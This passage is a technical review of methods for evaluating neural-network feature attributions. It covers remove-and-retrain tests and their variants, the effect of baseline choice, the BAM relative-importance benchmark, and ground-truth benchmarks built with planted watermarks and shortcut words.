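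Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. This is plausible when the network uses most of the useful information in the data, but not when it relies on a shortcut. Suppose a hospital's scanner leaves a mark on every scan that shows a tumour, and the network uses only the mark. Removing both the mark and the tumour would lower the retrained accuracy more than removing the mark alone, so an attribution that highlights both would score better than the correct one, which highlights only the mark.

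The ROAR experiments on artificial data show the same difference. In each example, only four of the 16 features carried a weak signal about the label, while all 16 shared a much larger random disturbance. The researchers tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 features without a signal first in line for removal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone, which the researchers took as evidence that ROAR can identify a bad ranking.

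ROAR was right about the data. But the model in this experiment was a least-squares fit, which generally gives some weight to the 12 features too, because it can use them to estimate the shared disturbance and subtract it from the four features that carry the signal. The original model used features that looked worthless under ROAR, so the fall in accuracy without retraining partly reflected the model's real reliance on them.

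### Two failures with redundant features

Removal tests also fail when one feature can substitute for another. Take f = max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), again with a baseline of 0. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, because the other is still there. The deletion curve is 1, 1, 0 in either order, so the test cannot distinguish the two rankings. The rationale {x₁} has a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst value possible here, and a sufficiency of 0, the best. Infidelity with one feature removed at a time is lowest for the scores (0, 0), as if neither feature mattered. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe this failure for a logical "or" of two active inputs, where the test wrongly makes whichever input is removed first look useless.

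Retraining does not help here, and it introduces another failure. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ throughout the data and the trained model uses only x₁. The correct attribution gives all the credit to x₁. ROAR removes x₁ and trains a new model, which learns to use x₂ and is just as accurate, so the result suggests that x₁ did not matter. An incorrect attribution that credits x₂ scores equally well, because the new model can then use x₁. Deletion on the original model would distinguish the two attributions, since its output changes only when x₁ is removed. Zhou and colleagues point out that different features often lead to the same accuracy, so this problem is practical as well as theoretical.

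Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and measure accuracy at several levels of removal, expecting a sudden drop once every copy of the information is gone. The drop shows that the features were redundant, but not which one the original model used.

### Hiding which pixels are missing

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the pattern of the missing pixels. For example, the task might be to classify pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. If an attribution correctly highlights the object, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a grey patch on the same side. A retrained network can use the patch's position to classify the picture, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the correct attribution a bad score.

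Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this happens on real data. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but gave it only the masks, which show which pixels an attribution method had selected. It saw no colours at all and still reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. Their analysis splits the information that an altered image x′ carries about its class C, where M is the mask:

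I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure, and the second is the information in the mask. The third term cancels the second if the mask is hard to recover from the altered image. When every missing pixel has the same grey value, the mask is easy to recover, so the third term is close to zero and the mask inflates the accuracy.

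Rong and colleagues therefore replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled-in pixels by their exact fit to the formula.

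One study compared how eight attribution methods ranked when the most important pixels were removed first and when the least important were removed first. With grey filling and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With blended filling, the correlation was 0.61. Blended filling also made retraining almost unnecessary, because the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels went first (0.15 with grey filling) and 0.94 when the least important did (0.09 with grey filling).

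This led to ROAD ("remove and debias"), which uses the blended filling and skips the retraining. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR on the same hardware. Because ROAD tests the original model, it also avoids the objection about new models and the failure with copied features. However, the evidence for ROAD is mostly that different versions of the test agree, which they could do even if they shared a bias. The eight methods tested were also all variants of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

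### A preference for smooth maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such a shared bias. They blurred attribution maps before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet blurred maps got better ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and better ROAD scores in 78 of 81.

They attribute this to the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, they compared two controls that don't use the model. After retraining, accuracy was 62.0% with a random 90% of the pixels removed, but only 5.3% with one random rectangle of the same size removed. The rectangle lowers accuracy more because it removes whole parts of the bird, while scattered gaps leave traces of every part.

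A small example shows how a worthless map can get a better ROAR score than a truthful one. The label equals the first of two random bits, and the attribution truthfully shows which bit the model relies on. When the model relies on the second bit, ROAR removes that bit, and a retrained model can still predict the label from the first. A filter that discards the attribution and always ranks the first bit highest gets a better score because ROAR then removes the label's only source every time.

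Better scores after blurring are not conclusive by themselves, because averaging away noise can bring a map closer to the truth without adding information. The random rectangle is stronger evidence because it contained nothing to denoise. It also casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad in the original experiments. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image, so some of the two methods' large advantage may come from the shape of what they removed. Song and colleagues do not want researchers to abandon ROAR, but advise reporting a map's total variation, a measure of how much it changes from pixel to pixel, along with its score.

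### Fine-tuning once on random gaps

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, keep some extra training but separate it from the attributions. They fine-tune the model once, on inputs from which they have removed random features, up to a share β of the whole. The model gets used to gaps, and since the gaps are random, it can't learn a link between their shape and the class. The evaluator then removes a random part of the s highest-scored features and measures the loss of accuracy:

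FFid⁺ = average of [1(y = f(x)) − P(y = f(x after removal))]

The first term is 1 if the model classifies the full input correctly and 0 otherwise. The second is the probability that the model is still correct after a random removal. The share of the top features removed is min(α, βd/s), where α is the share the evaluator wants to remove and d is the number of features in the input. With 1,000 pixels, β = 0.1, s = 400 and α = 0.5, the evaluator wants to remove 200 pixels, but the cap allows only 100. The cap keeps removals no larger than those used in fine-tuning. A companion score, FFid⁻, is computed by removing low-scored features instead.

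To check the test, Zheng and colleagues took a reasonable explanation and replaced more and more of it with noise, so that they knew the right order of quality in advance. Removing the top features should do less damage the noisier the explanation is, so a perfect test has a rank correlation of −1 with the amount of noise. On CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs, they got these correlations:

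| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Removal without retraining | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| R-Fidelity (random removal, no fine-tuning) | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

For Grad-CAM, ROAR put the explanations in almost exactly the wrong order. F-Fidelity did best but was far from perfect. On Tiny ImageNet, a second set of photographs, F-Fidelity ordered the explanations perfectly for both methods. For sentiment in film reviews, plain removal without retraining already gave −1.00, so retraining is not always worthwhile.

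The check has a weakness, because noise makes a map more speckled as well as less correct, so a test that merely favoured smooth maps could also recover the right order. The fine-tuned network also differs slightly from the model that the attribution explains, though much less than a network trained from scratch does. Zheng and colleagues also proved, under idealised assumptions, that FFid⁺ rises until s reaches the number of most influential features and then falls, which would let an evaluator estimate how many features mattered.

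### Choosing what to put in the gap

The results of removal tests without retraining depend heavily on the replacement value, even for a linear model. Take f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 5). With a baseline of zero, removing x₂ lowers the output by 5 and removing x₁ lowers it by 3, so the best ranking starts with x₂. If the baseline is instead each feature's average in the data, say 0 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, removing x₂ lowers the output by only 1 and removing x₁ still lowers it by 3, so the best ranking starts with x₁.

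Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this for linear models. Replacing features with zero favours Integrated Gradients, occlusion and gradient × input, while adding uniform noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. When they compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and changed only the replacement, the deletion ranking shifted a great deal.

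The insertion ranking was steadier, but for a bad reason. Insertion starts from a blank image, and 80% of its score came from images far outside the training distribution. The methods that bring the network back from there fastest therefore score highest. With deletion, 80% of the score came from fairly natural images. An earlier proposal combined the two removal orders to steady the ranking, but Picard and colleagues found that this did not fully work with more methods and replacements.

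Ideally, the replacement for removed pixels takes away information while keeping the image close to the network's training data. None of the existing replacements did both well, and the network assigned a class with high confidence to most of the supposedly blank images. An alternative is to generate an image for each network that sets every feature in its second-to-last layer to zero. This improves the trade-off but makes networks harder to compare, because each has its own replacement.

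If a model reads its input as a list of tokens, such as words or video patches, shortening the list truly removes features. *READ* reports results both for shortened lists and for patches filled with the average of the clip. Shortening the list avoids having to choose a fill colour, but it may give a model trained only on complete clips an unfamiliar kind of input.

A test can also favour a method because both use the same operation. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing, which scores features by setting them to zero inside a language model, should be nearly unbeatable on a deletion test that measures the change in probability. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* optimises the insertion and deletion areas directly. A high score then shows that the optimisation worked, so the paper also scores its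 maps with a different replacement for the removed features.

### What an evaluator has to report

Akter (2026) points out in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that the replacement value, the regions and the order of removal can each change the outcome. A score reported without these details is hard to interpret. Sarpong and Commey include the baseline among the assumptions that every study should state.

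The step size determines which mistakes the test can detect. If an evaluator removes two features at a time from f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, the outputs are 6, 1 and 0 whether the ranking starts with x₁ or x₂, so a ranking that wrongly puts x₂ first scores the same as the correct one. The stopping point also matters, because the images become less natural as more features are removed.

Evaluators should state the order of removal, since removing the most important features first tests the top of the ranking and removing the least important first tests the bottom. They should also state whether a high or low score is good. The language-model study just mentioned removes 5% of the tokens at a time and records how often the predicted class changes, so in its version of deletion a large area under the curve is good.

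The result can also depend on which class the evaluator tracks and whether its output is measured as a raw score or a probability. The evaluator may track the predicted class or the true class, which differ when the model is wrong. To see the effect of scale, suppose a network gives "dog" a raw score of 2 and "cat" a score of 0, so the probability of "dog" is 0.88. If removing some pixels raises the "cat" score to 3 and leaves the "dog" score unchanged, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.27. Those pixels were important for "dog" as measured by probability but irrelevant as measured by raw score. Gevaert and colleagues use raw scores.

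An evaluator should also state how the test breaks ties. With Integrated Gradients, for example, all pixels that match the baseline tie at zero, and software may remove them row by row from the top of the image. An evaluator can also remove random pixels and a random rectangle as controls, to show how much of a score comes from the protocol alone.

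## Controlling how much one feature matters relative to another

In a removal test, the evaluator infers what mattered to a model from the damage done by removing part of the input. Another approach is to arrange the training data so that a feature is useful to one network and useless to another, and check whether the attribution scores differ accordingly. Yang and Kim (2019) built a benchmark on this idea, which they first called BIM and renamed BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods) in a revised version of the paper. The test requires only that a dog in a photograph score higher for a network that recognises animals than for one that recognises rooms, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide what score the dog should get. Yang and Kim call this relative feature importance. It avoids much of the trouble with baselines, because the evaluator compares scores from the same method with the same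 baseline.

### One set of images with two sets of labels

Yang and Kim took objects of 10 classes from COCO, a photograph collection in which people have marked the outline of each object. They scaled each object to between a third and a half of the size of a scene image and pasted it at a random position into scenes of 10 classes, such as bedroom and bamboo forest. This produced 100,000 images, each with an object label and a scene label. The PyPI page for the released software, *BAM*, lists 90,000 images for training and 10,000 for validation.

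They then trained two ResNet-50 networks on these images, an object model on the object labels and a scene model on the scene labels. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the presence of a dog doesn't help the scene model identify the scene.

That is a fact about the data, and a network might still respond to the dog. Yang and Kim therefore tested both models on images with one part missing:

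| Test images | Object model | Scene model |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without an object | 9.7% | 93.6% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Removing the objects barely lowered the scene model's accuracy, but it reduced the object model's accuracy to about 10%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes.

Zhou and colleagues object that the altered images are out of distribution, which could by itself explain the two falls to about 10%. The objection is weaker for the accuracies that stayed high, since the scene model was never trained on scenes without an object but still classified them correctly.

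Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods Without Ground Truth*, make the more basic complaint that such benchmarks assume a network cannot learn an irrelevant object. The results in the table address much of this complaint for these models. *Best of both worlds* (2021) used a similar check and also concluded that neither model relies on the part of the image it should ignore.

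### A dog in more and more classes

The object and scene models are two extremes. To get intermediate levels of importance, Yang and Kim trained ten more scene models. For the first, they added dogs only to the bamboo forests and left the other nine classes without objects. For the next, they added dogs to two classes, and so on up to all ten. They call the share of classes with dogs the commonality, k.

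When k = 0.1, the presence of a dog means the scene is a bamboo forest. When k = 0.5, it narrows the scene to five classes, and when k = 1, it gives no information about the class. The dog should therefore matter less for classifying bamboo forests as k grows.

Yang and Kim checked this by removing the dog from the test images. For the model with k = 0.1, accuracy on bamboo forests dropped from 97% to 78%. The drop stayed between about 14 and 21 points up to k = 0.6 and was close to zero from k = 0.7 onwards, so the ten models have closer to two levels of importance than ten. One reason may be that the absence of a dog is also informative. When six classes have dogs, an image without one is more likely to belong to one of the other four.

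Zhou and colleagues add that a model trained on such data could have ignored the dog, since the bamboo was also visible. The 19-point drop suggests that this model used the dog, but the data alone could not guarantee that it would.

### The model contrast score

All three BAM scores start from the average attribution inside the object's outline:

g(f, x) = Σ eᵢ(f, x)·mᵢ / Σ mᵢ

eᵢ(f, x) is the score that the attribution method gives to pixel i of image x for model f, and mᵢ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. G(f) is the average of g over images that the model classifies correctly. Yang and Kim leave out misclassified images so that the model's mistakes do not count against the attribution method.

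The model contrast score compares two models on the same images:

MCS = G(f₁) − G(f₂)

The object matters to f₁ and matters less or not at all to f₂, so a higher contrast score is better. Suppose the object covers four pixels, which score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 for the object model and 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 for the scene model. The averages are 0.6 and 0.1, so the contrast is 0.5.

Because of the subtraction, a blank map gets a contrast score of 0. It would get full marks if the evaluator only checked for low scores on the irrelevant object.

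For the models with dogs in some classes, f₁ is the model with commonality k and f₂ is the model with dogs in every class. Yang and Kim correlate the contrast with the drop in accuracy across values of k. Given how that drop behaves, a method can get a high correlation by separating the models below k = 0.7 from those above.

### The input dependence rate

This score needs only the scene model. It compares an image with a pasted object to the same scene without it, and looks at the same region in both:

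IDR = share of image pairs with g(f, x with object) < g(f, x without object)

The object covers part of the scene that the model could have used, so the region should score lower when the object is there. Suppose that in five pairs of images, the region's average scores with and without the object are 0.1 and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, 0.0 and 0.1, 0.30 and 0.35, and 0.5 and 0.2. The region scores lower with the object in four of the five pairs, so the rate is 80%. The other 20% are false positives, images in which the map would mislead a viewer into thinking that the object helped. Random regions give a rate of 50%.

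The rate doesn't reflect the size of the difference, and it can be misleading when the object covers something equally useless to the model, such as a patch of blank wall. Both averages should then be near zero, and which one is lower depends on noise. A method could also get a perfect rate by giving every pasted object a low score regardless of what the model had learned. Its contrast score would be zero, so it is worth computing both the rate and the contrast score.

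### The input independence rate

An explanation should also stay the same when a change to the image makes no difference to the model. Yang and Kim look for a patch δ that is easy to see but leaves the model's output almost unchanged, by minimising

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² − η₁‖δ‖² + R

The first term keeps the output where it was, the second keeps the patch from fading to nothing, and R keeps the pixel values valid and the change inside the chosen region. The search starts from a picture of a dog, so the result still looks like one. This matters because people are more easily misled by a highlighted dog than by highlighted noise. The score is

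IIR = share of images with |g(f, x + δ) − g(f, x)| / g(f, x) < t

with t = 10%. If the patch moves the region's average from 0.50 to 0.53 in one image and from 0.40 to 0.38 in another, the changes are 6% and 5%, and both images pass. If it moves the average from 0.20 to 0.30 in a third and from 0.02 to 0.03 in a fourth, both changes are 50% and both fail, although nobody would notice the last one on a heatmap. The rate is 50%.

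The test can run on any model with accessible gradients and needs no special training data, but its premise is not always true. For example, if f = max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of 0, and the patch raises x₁ from 0.5 to 1 while x₂ stays at 1, the output is 1 before and after. SHAP's score for x₁ still doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5, because x₁ alone would now produce the whole output. The test would count this as a false positive even though SHAP followed its definition exactly.

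### What the 2019 models showed

Yang and Kim compared six common attribution methods on ResNet-50 networks. They also computed the contrast score for TCAV, which gives one score to a whole concept, such as "dog", instead of scoring pixels.

Grad-CAM and TCAV had high contrast scores over 10,000 images, and they also followed the accuracy drop most closely as dogs appeared in more classes. The other methods changed much less. Guided Backpropagation changed least, and the edges of the dog stayed visible in its maps at every value of k.

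Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the best input dependence rates. They were also the only methods that did well with the dog patch. For most of the others, the attribution of the patched region changed by more than 10% in over 80% of the images. Each of these two rates comes from only 100 images, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, and small differences between methods could be due to chance.

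The plain gradient thus did well on both rates and badly on the contrast score. A larger version of the benchmark helps to explain why. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, extended the data to 53 object classes, 100 scene classes and about 2.6 million training images. They used an object detector to discard cut-outs that were unrecognisable scraps, and scenes that already contained an object. These are their results for ResNet-50:

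| Method | Object's score, object model | Object's score, scene model | Contrast (MCS) | Contrast in shares | False positives between images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.071 | 0.310 | 0.5% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.301 | 20.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 0.285 | 11.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.754 | 0.261 | 0.492 | 0.205 | 9.0% |
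| Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation | 0.293 | 0.025 | 0.268 | about 0.65 | 20.3% |

(The last method passes positive signals back through the network and subtracts the map for "any other class". The last column is the input dependence rate turned round, so lower is better.)

Grad-CAM has by far the highest contrast, but its scores are large everywhere. Its object score is about 2.9 times as high for the object model as for the scene model, while the plain gradient's is 4.7 times as high. Multiplying all of a method's scores by ten would also multiply its contrast by ten. The input dependence rate depends only on which of two numbers is smaller, so scale has no effect on it.

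Li and colleagues therefore compute the share of the whole map's attribution that falls on the object, and take the difference in that share between the two models. Grad-CAM drops from first place to last on this measure. Its map for ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 cells, which spill over the object's outline. On VGG-16, where the map has 14 by 14 cells, it comes second. I would trust the share-based measure more for comparing methods, though it penalises a coarse map centred on the right object.

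### Multiplying by the input

Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, which both multiply by the input, did badly with the dog patch. A linear model with two pixels inside the patch shows how this happens. The weights are 0.5 and −0.25, and both pixels equal 1 before the patch raises them to 3 and 5. The pixels' total contribution is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 before and 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25 after, so the output does not change.

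Yang and Kim count only positive scores because they are looking for false positives. The plain gradient gives the region an average of 0.25 both times, so it passes. Gradient × input rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and fails badly. The dog changes the pixel values, which raises the score even though the model uses those values in the same way. Yang and Kim therefore question the common practice of multiplying a map by the image.

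However, their rule of dropping negative scores contributes to the result. If we keep the negative score, gradient × input has the same average before and after the patch, so it passes too. In a linear model, dropping negative scores causes the whole failure. The effect may be smaller in a deep network, which is not linear, but anyone who repeats the test should report results with and without negative scores. Multiplying by the input can't be the full explanation, because SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation don't do this and also did badly.

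More recent evidence supports the concern. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some of which had a translucent watermark. In one dataset the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, and in another it was on half of each. The first network's performance (the area under the ROC curve) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark was uninformative, which shows that it used the watermark. Its attributions should therefore give the watermark more weight than the other network's attributions do.

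They did, but only slightly. For the five methods tested, the difference between the two kinds of training explained 2% to 3% of the variation in the watermark's relative importance, while the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 61% to 70%. The comparison is imperfect, because a network may benefit from detecting an uninformative watermark so that it can discount it when it covers part of the animal. But the watermark's relative importance was even higher for networks that had never seen one in training.

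Clark and colleagues then stored the same pictures with reversed brightness values, so that darker pixels had higher numbers. Two of the methods, including a gradient-based version of SHAP, now gave the watermarked area less importance with the watermark than without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of training. The pictures looked identical and the retrained networks performed about as well as before, so the likely cause is how brightness was encoded.

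### Limits, and what later benchmarks changed

The BAM scores test for features that get too much credit. If the scene model relies on a bedroom's window and the map omits it, neither of the two rates will detect the omission. Yang and Kim say measures for such omissions remain to be developed.

Averaging over a region also hides detail. If a dog covers 100 pixels, a map that gives each of them 0.2 has the same average as one that gives 20 of them a score of 1 and the rest 0. The second map may show only the dog's outline, as Guided Backpropagation tends to. Zhou and colleagues point out that the pixels just outside a cut-out's outline also reveal the object's shape. A network could legitimately use those pixels, and the average would miss this.

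Yang and Kim chose the 10% threshold because it was roughly the point where they could see a difference in most maps, and they say the right value depends on the application. They also computed the average change without a threshold and got roughly the same ranking.

The pasted images also look unnatural. Yang and Kim reply that this does not harm their findings, because the object's pixels only mark out a region. This supports comparing methods within the benchmark, but it is not evidence that they would rank the same on ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues found reasons to doubt that they would, even within their extended version of the benchmark. The plain gradient again had the fewest false positives, but Grad-CAM, which had been about as good in 2019, had false-positive rates of 9.0% on ResNet-50 and 19.6% on VGG-16. Rankings also shifted when they changed the training settings of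 the same network. They call it questionable to generalise from either benchmark to other data.

Later work also compares models but covers a wider range of cases. *Best of both worlds* applies the contrast score to concept-based methods on another dataset. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs purpose-built models with synthetic data, which gives absolute rather than relative knowledge of what matters, and its tests exposed a discrepancy in how a popular library implements a method. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) returns to natural photographs and compares 13 methods on 8 networks, including vision transformers, which the 2019 results do not cover. This makes its evaluation more realistic and varied, but its masks mark where the object is, not what the network used.

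### A check before studies with people

Yang and Kim propose their tests as a pre-check, to run before a study with human subjects and not in place of one, because the tests cost so much less. The software comes with the trained models, so an evaluator has to supply only the attribution method. (The prebuilt package is from 2019 and targets Python 2, so the code may need some porting.)

The argument works best for rejecting methods. If a method's map highlights the dog equally for a network that recognises dogs and for one that ignores them, there is little reason to expect the method to be more reliable on a network whose workings nobody has checked. A good result is weaker evidence, given how much the rankings changed between two networks, and whether it predicts any benefit to people has to be tested separately. An evaluator should at least retrain the object and scene models with the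 type of network she intends to explain, since a method's rank on ResNet-50 may not hold for that type.

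## Building data and models in which the answer is known

With the BAM benchmark, an evaluator knows only that a dog should score higher for one network than for another. If she controls more of the data or the model, she can know which features the network uses and check an attribution against them. She can plant a feature in real photographs or texts and make it necessary for the correct prediction, generate all the data herself, or set the network's weights by hand. More control makes the answer more certain but the network less like the ones people want explained.

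### Scoring an attribution against a known answer

Suppose an image has nine pixels and the model uses only the four in the top-left corner, shown in bold. An attribution method gives these scores, which add up to 25:

| **10** | **4** | 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | **1** | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |

Evaluators use several rules to compare such a map with the truth:

| Rule | What it measures | Result here |
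|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Whether the highest-scored pixel is a true one | Hit |
| Intersection over union | Pixels that are both true and at or above a cutoff, divided by pixels that are either | 0.6 with a cutoff of 3, 0.4 with a cutoff of 4 |
| Relevance mass | Share of the total score that falls on true pixels | 18/25 = 0.72 |
| Rank accuracy | Share of true pixels among the top k, where k is the number of true pixels | 3/4 = 0.75 |
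| Similarity | The smaller of the two maps' values at each pixel, added up after scaling each map to a total of 1 | 0.57 |

For the last rule, the true map gives each of its four pixels 0.25, and the attribution gives them 0.40, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.04. Taking the smaller value at each pixel gives 0.25, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.04, which add up to 0.57.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, proposed relevance mass and rank accuracy because the older measures, the pointing game and intersection over union, have known faults. In ordinary photographs the object is often in the middle, so a fixed guess at the centre does well in the pointing game. Intersection over union rewards a map for covering the whole object, although a network may need only part of it. If a map put all its relevance on one pixel of a four-pixel object, its relevance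 mass would be 1 but its intersection over union only 0.25.

Relevance mass depends on the size of the true area. In this example, a map with the same score everywhere would get 4/9, or 0.44, so a value of 0.72 is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the image the true pixels cover.

When the ground truth also includes how much each feature matters, the Spearman rank correlation measures how closely the attribution's ranking of the features matches the true ranking.

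### Making a planted feature indispensable

As with the dogs in BAM's bamboo forests, a network can ignore a planted feature if the rest of the image also predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues prevent this by making the original content a poor guide to the label:

1. Keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With two classes, a model that uses only the original content can then expect an accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.5, the limit is 50%.
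2. Change the image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every image now labelled positive.
3. Train a network on the altered data. If its accuracy is clearly above the limit, it must be using the change.

A test set of 200 images is enough to rule out luck. With r = 0.5, a network that ignored the watermark would reach 60% accuracy about three times in a thousand, and 95% almost never.

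The true area has to include every place where a change could appear. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge, so a map that highlights that edge is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore include both edges in the true area for every image, which they say earlier benchmarks often failed to do.

With r = 0.5, researchers trained 100 networks to distinguish similar species of birds. Each dataset had one kind of change: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so nearly all the relevance mass should have fallen inside the changed area. None of the five methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed it there. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the mass in areas covering 40% of the image,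 where a random map would place 40%.

The maps often showed a watermark better when it was present than when its absence had decided the output. The relevance mass in the changed area should have risen with accuracy during training, but it rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also did better with more visible watermarks, although people need the most help with faint ones.

When r is above 0.5, the network can use both the bird and the planted feature, and the right division of credit is less obvious. Zhou and colleagues apply SHAP's averaging to the network's accuracy. Suppose r = 0.8 and the network is always right. The watermark raises accuracy from 50% to 100% if added first and from at most 80% to 100% if added second, an average of at least 35 points. The bird adds at most 30 points if added first and nothing if added second, an average of at most 15. The watermark should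 therefore get at least 35/50, or 70%, of the credit. Many of the maps fell outside this range, including SHAP's for changes other than the watermark.

The same method works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network with an attention mechanism, which weights the words as it combines them, classified over 97% of the reviews correctly. Some researchers treat these weights as attributions, but the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 10.3% of the attention on average over eleven training runs.

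Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any real analysis, developers train a model that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it. This requires at least one extra training run for each kind of feature they worry about.

### Shortcut words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted words in film reviews and Wikipedia comments but left the original labels alone. They invented special words that do not occur in the data and used them in three ways:

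- Single word: A means class 0 and B means class 1.
- Word in context: A or B determines the label only if a third special word is also present.
- Ordered pair: A before B means class 0, and B before A means class 1.

They copied examples from the data, inserted the words at random positions, set the labels by the rule and added the altered copies to the original data, making it 20% larger. For the shortcuts with two words, they also inserted one of the words into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that a model had to learn the whole rule.

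Two checks confirmed that the models used the shortcuts. Models trained on the mixed data classified at least 99.7% of new shortcut examples correctly. Models trained on the original data classified only 50% correctly, so nothing else in those examples could have predicted the label.

Bastings and colleagues tested BERT, a transformer language model, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. Their main score, precision, is the same as rank accuracy. These are the results on long film reviews:

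| Model and method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, size of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
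| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

(Integrated Gradients used a mask token as its baseline for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM.)

The size of the gradient was clearly the best method for BERT but a poor one for the LSTM. Success with a single word also did not guarantee success with two, since gradient × input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 on the LSTM. An evaluator who tested only the simplest shortcut would have approved all four methods for the LSTM.

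A precision of about 0.5 on a two-word shortcut can mean that a method always finds one word and misses the other. Bastings and colleagues therefore also report how far down the ranking a reader must go to find both. On the Wikipedia comments, two versions of the LSTM's gradient had similar precisions on ordered pairs (0.56 and 0.60), but both words appeared only by rank 13 with one and rank 21 with the other.

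The two versions differ in how they turn a word's gradient into a score, a detail that many users would overlook. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list. Scoring the word by the L2 norm of this list (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) gave precisions of 0.87 or more for BERT, whereas averaging the entries gave 0.34 to 0.46. All these results come from a single training run per model, so small differences may be due to chance.

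*XAI-Units* extends the idea to a generative language model, a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct fine-tuned to answer with one fixed token whenever the prompt contains a trigger word. In the variant tuned to respond most reliably, deleting one word at a time put all the attribution on the trigger. A sampled estimate of SHAP values put 67% there, LIME 37% and Integrated Gradients 4%. Integrated Gradients may have scored so low because the straight line it follows from the baseline to a word passes through points that don't correspond to any word.

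In the variant that responds less reliably, no method put more than 8% on the trigger. The model itself may cause much of this drop, since a model that doesn't always respond to the trigger may also depend on the rest of the prompt. Deletion also has an advantage in this test, because removing the trigger is what changes the answer.

### Synthetic scenes

An evaluator who plants features in natural data still does not fully understand the rest of the data. If she generates the images herself, she can ensure that only the intended features are informative.

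Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions about the scenes, such as what colour a particular cube is. A small program generates each question and its answer, and also identifies the objects needed to answer it. The test set has 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones that may involve several.

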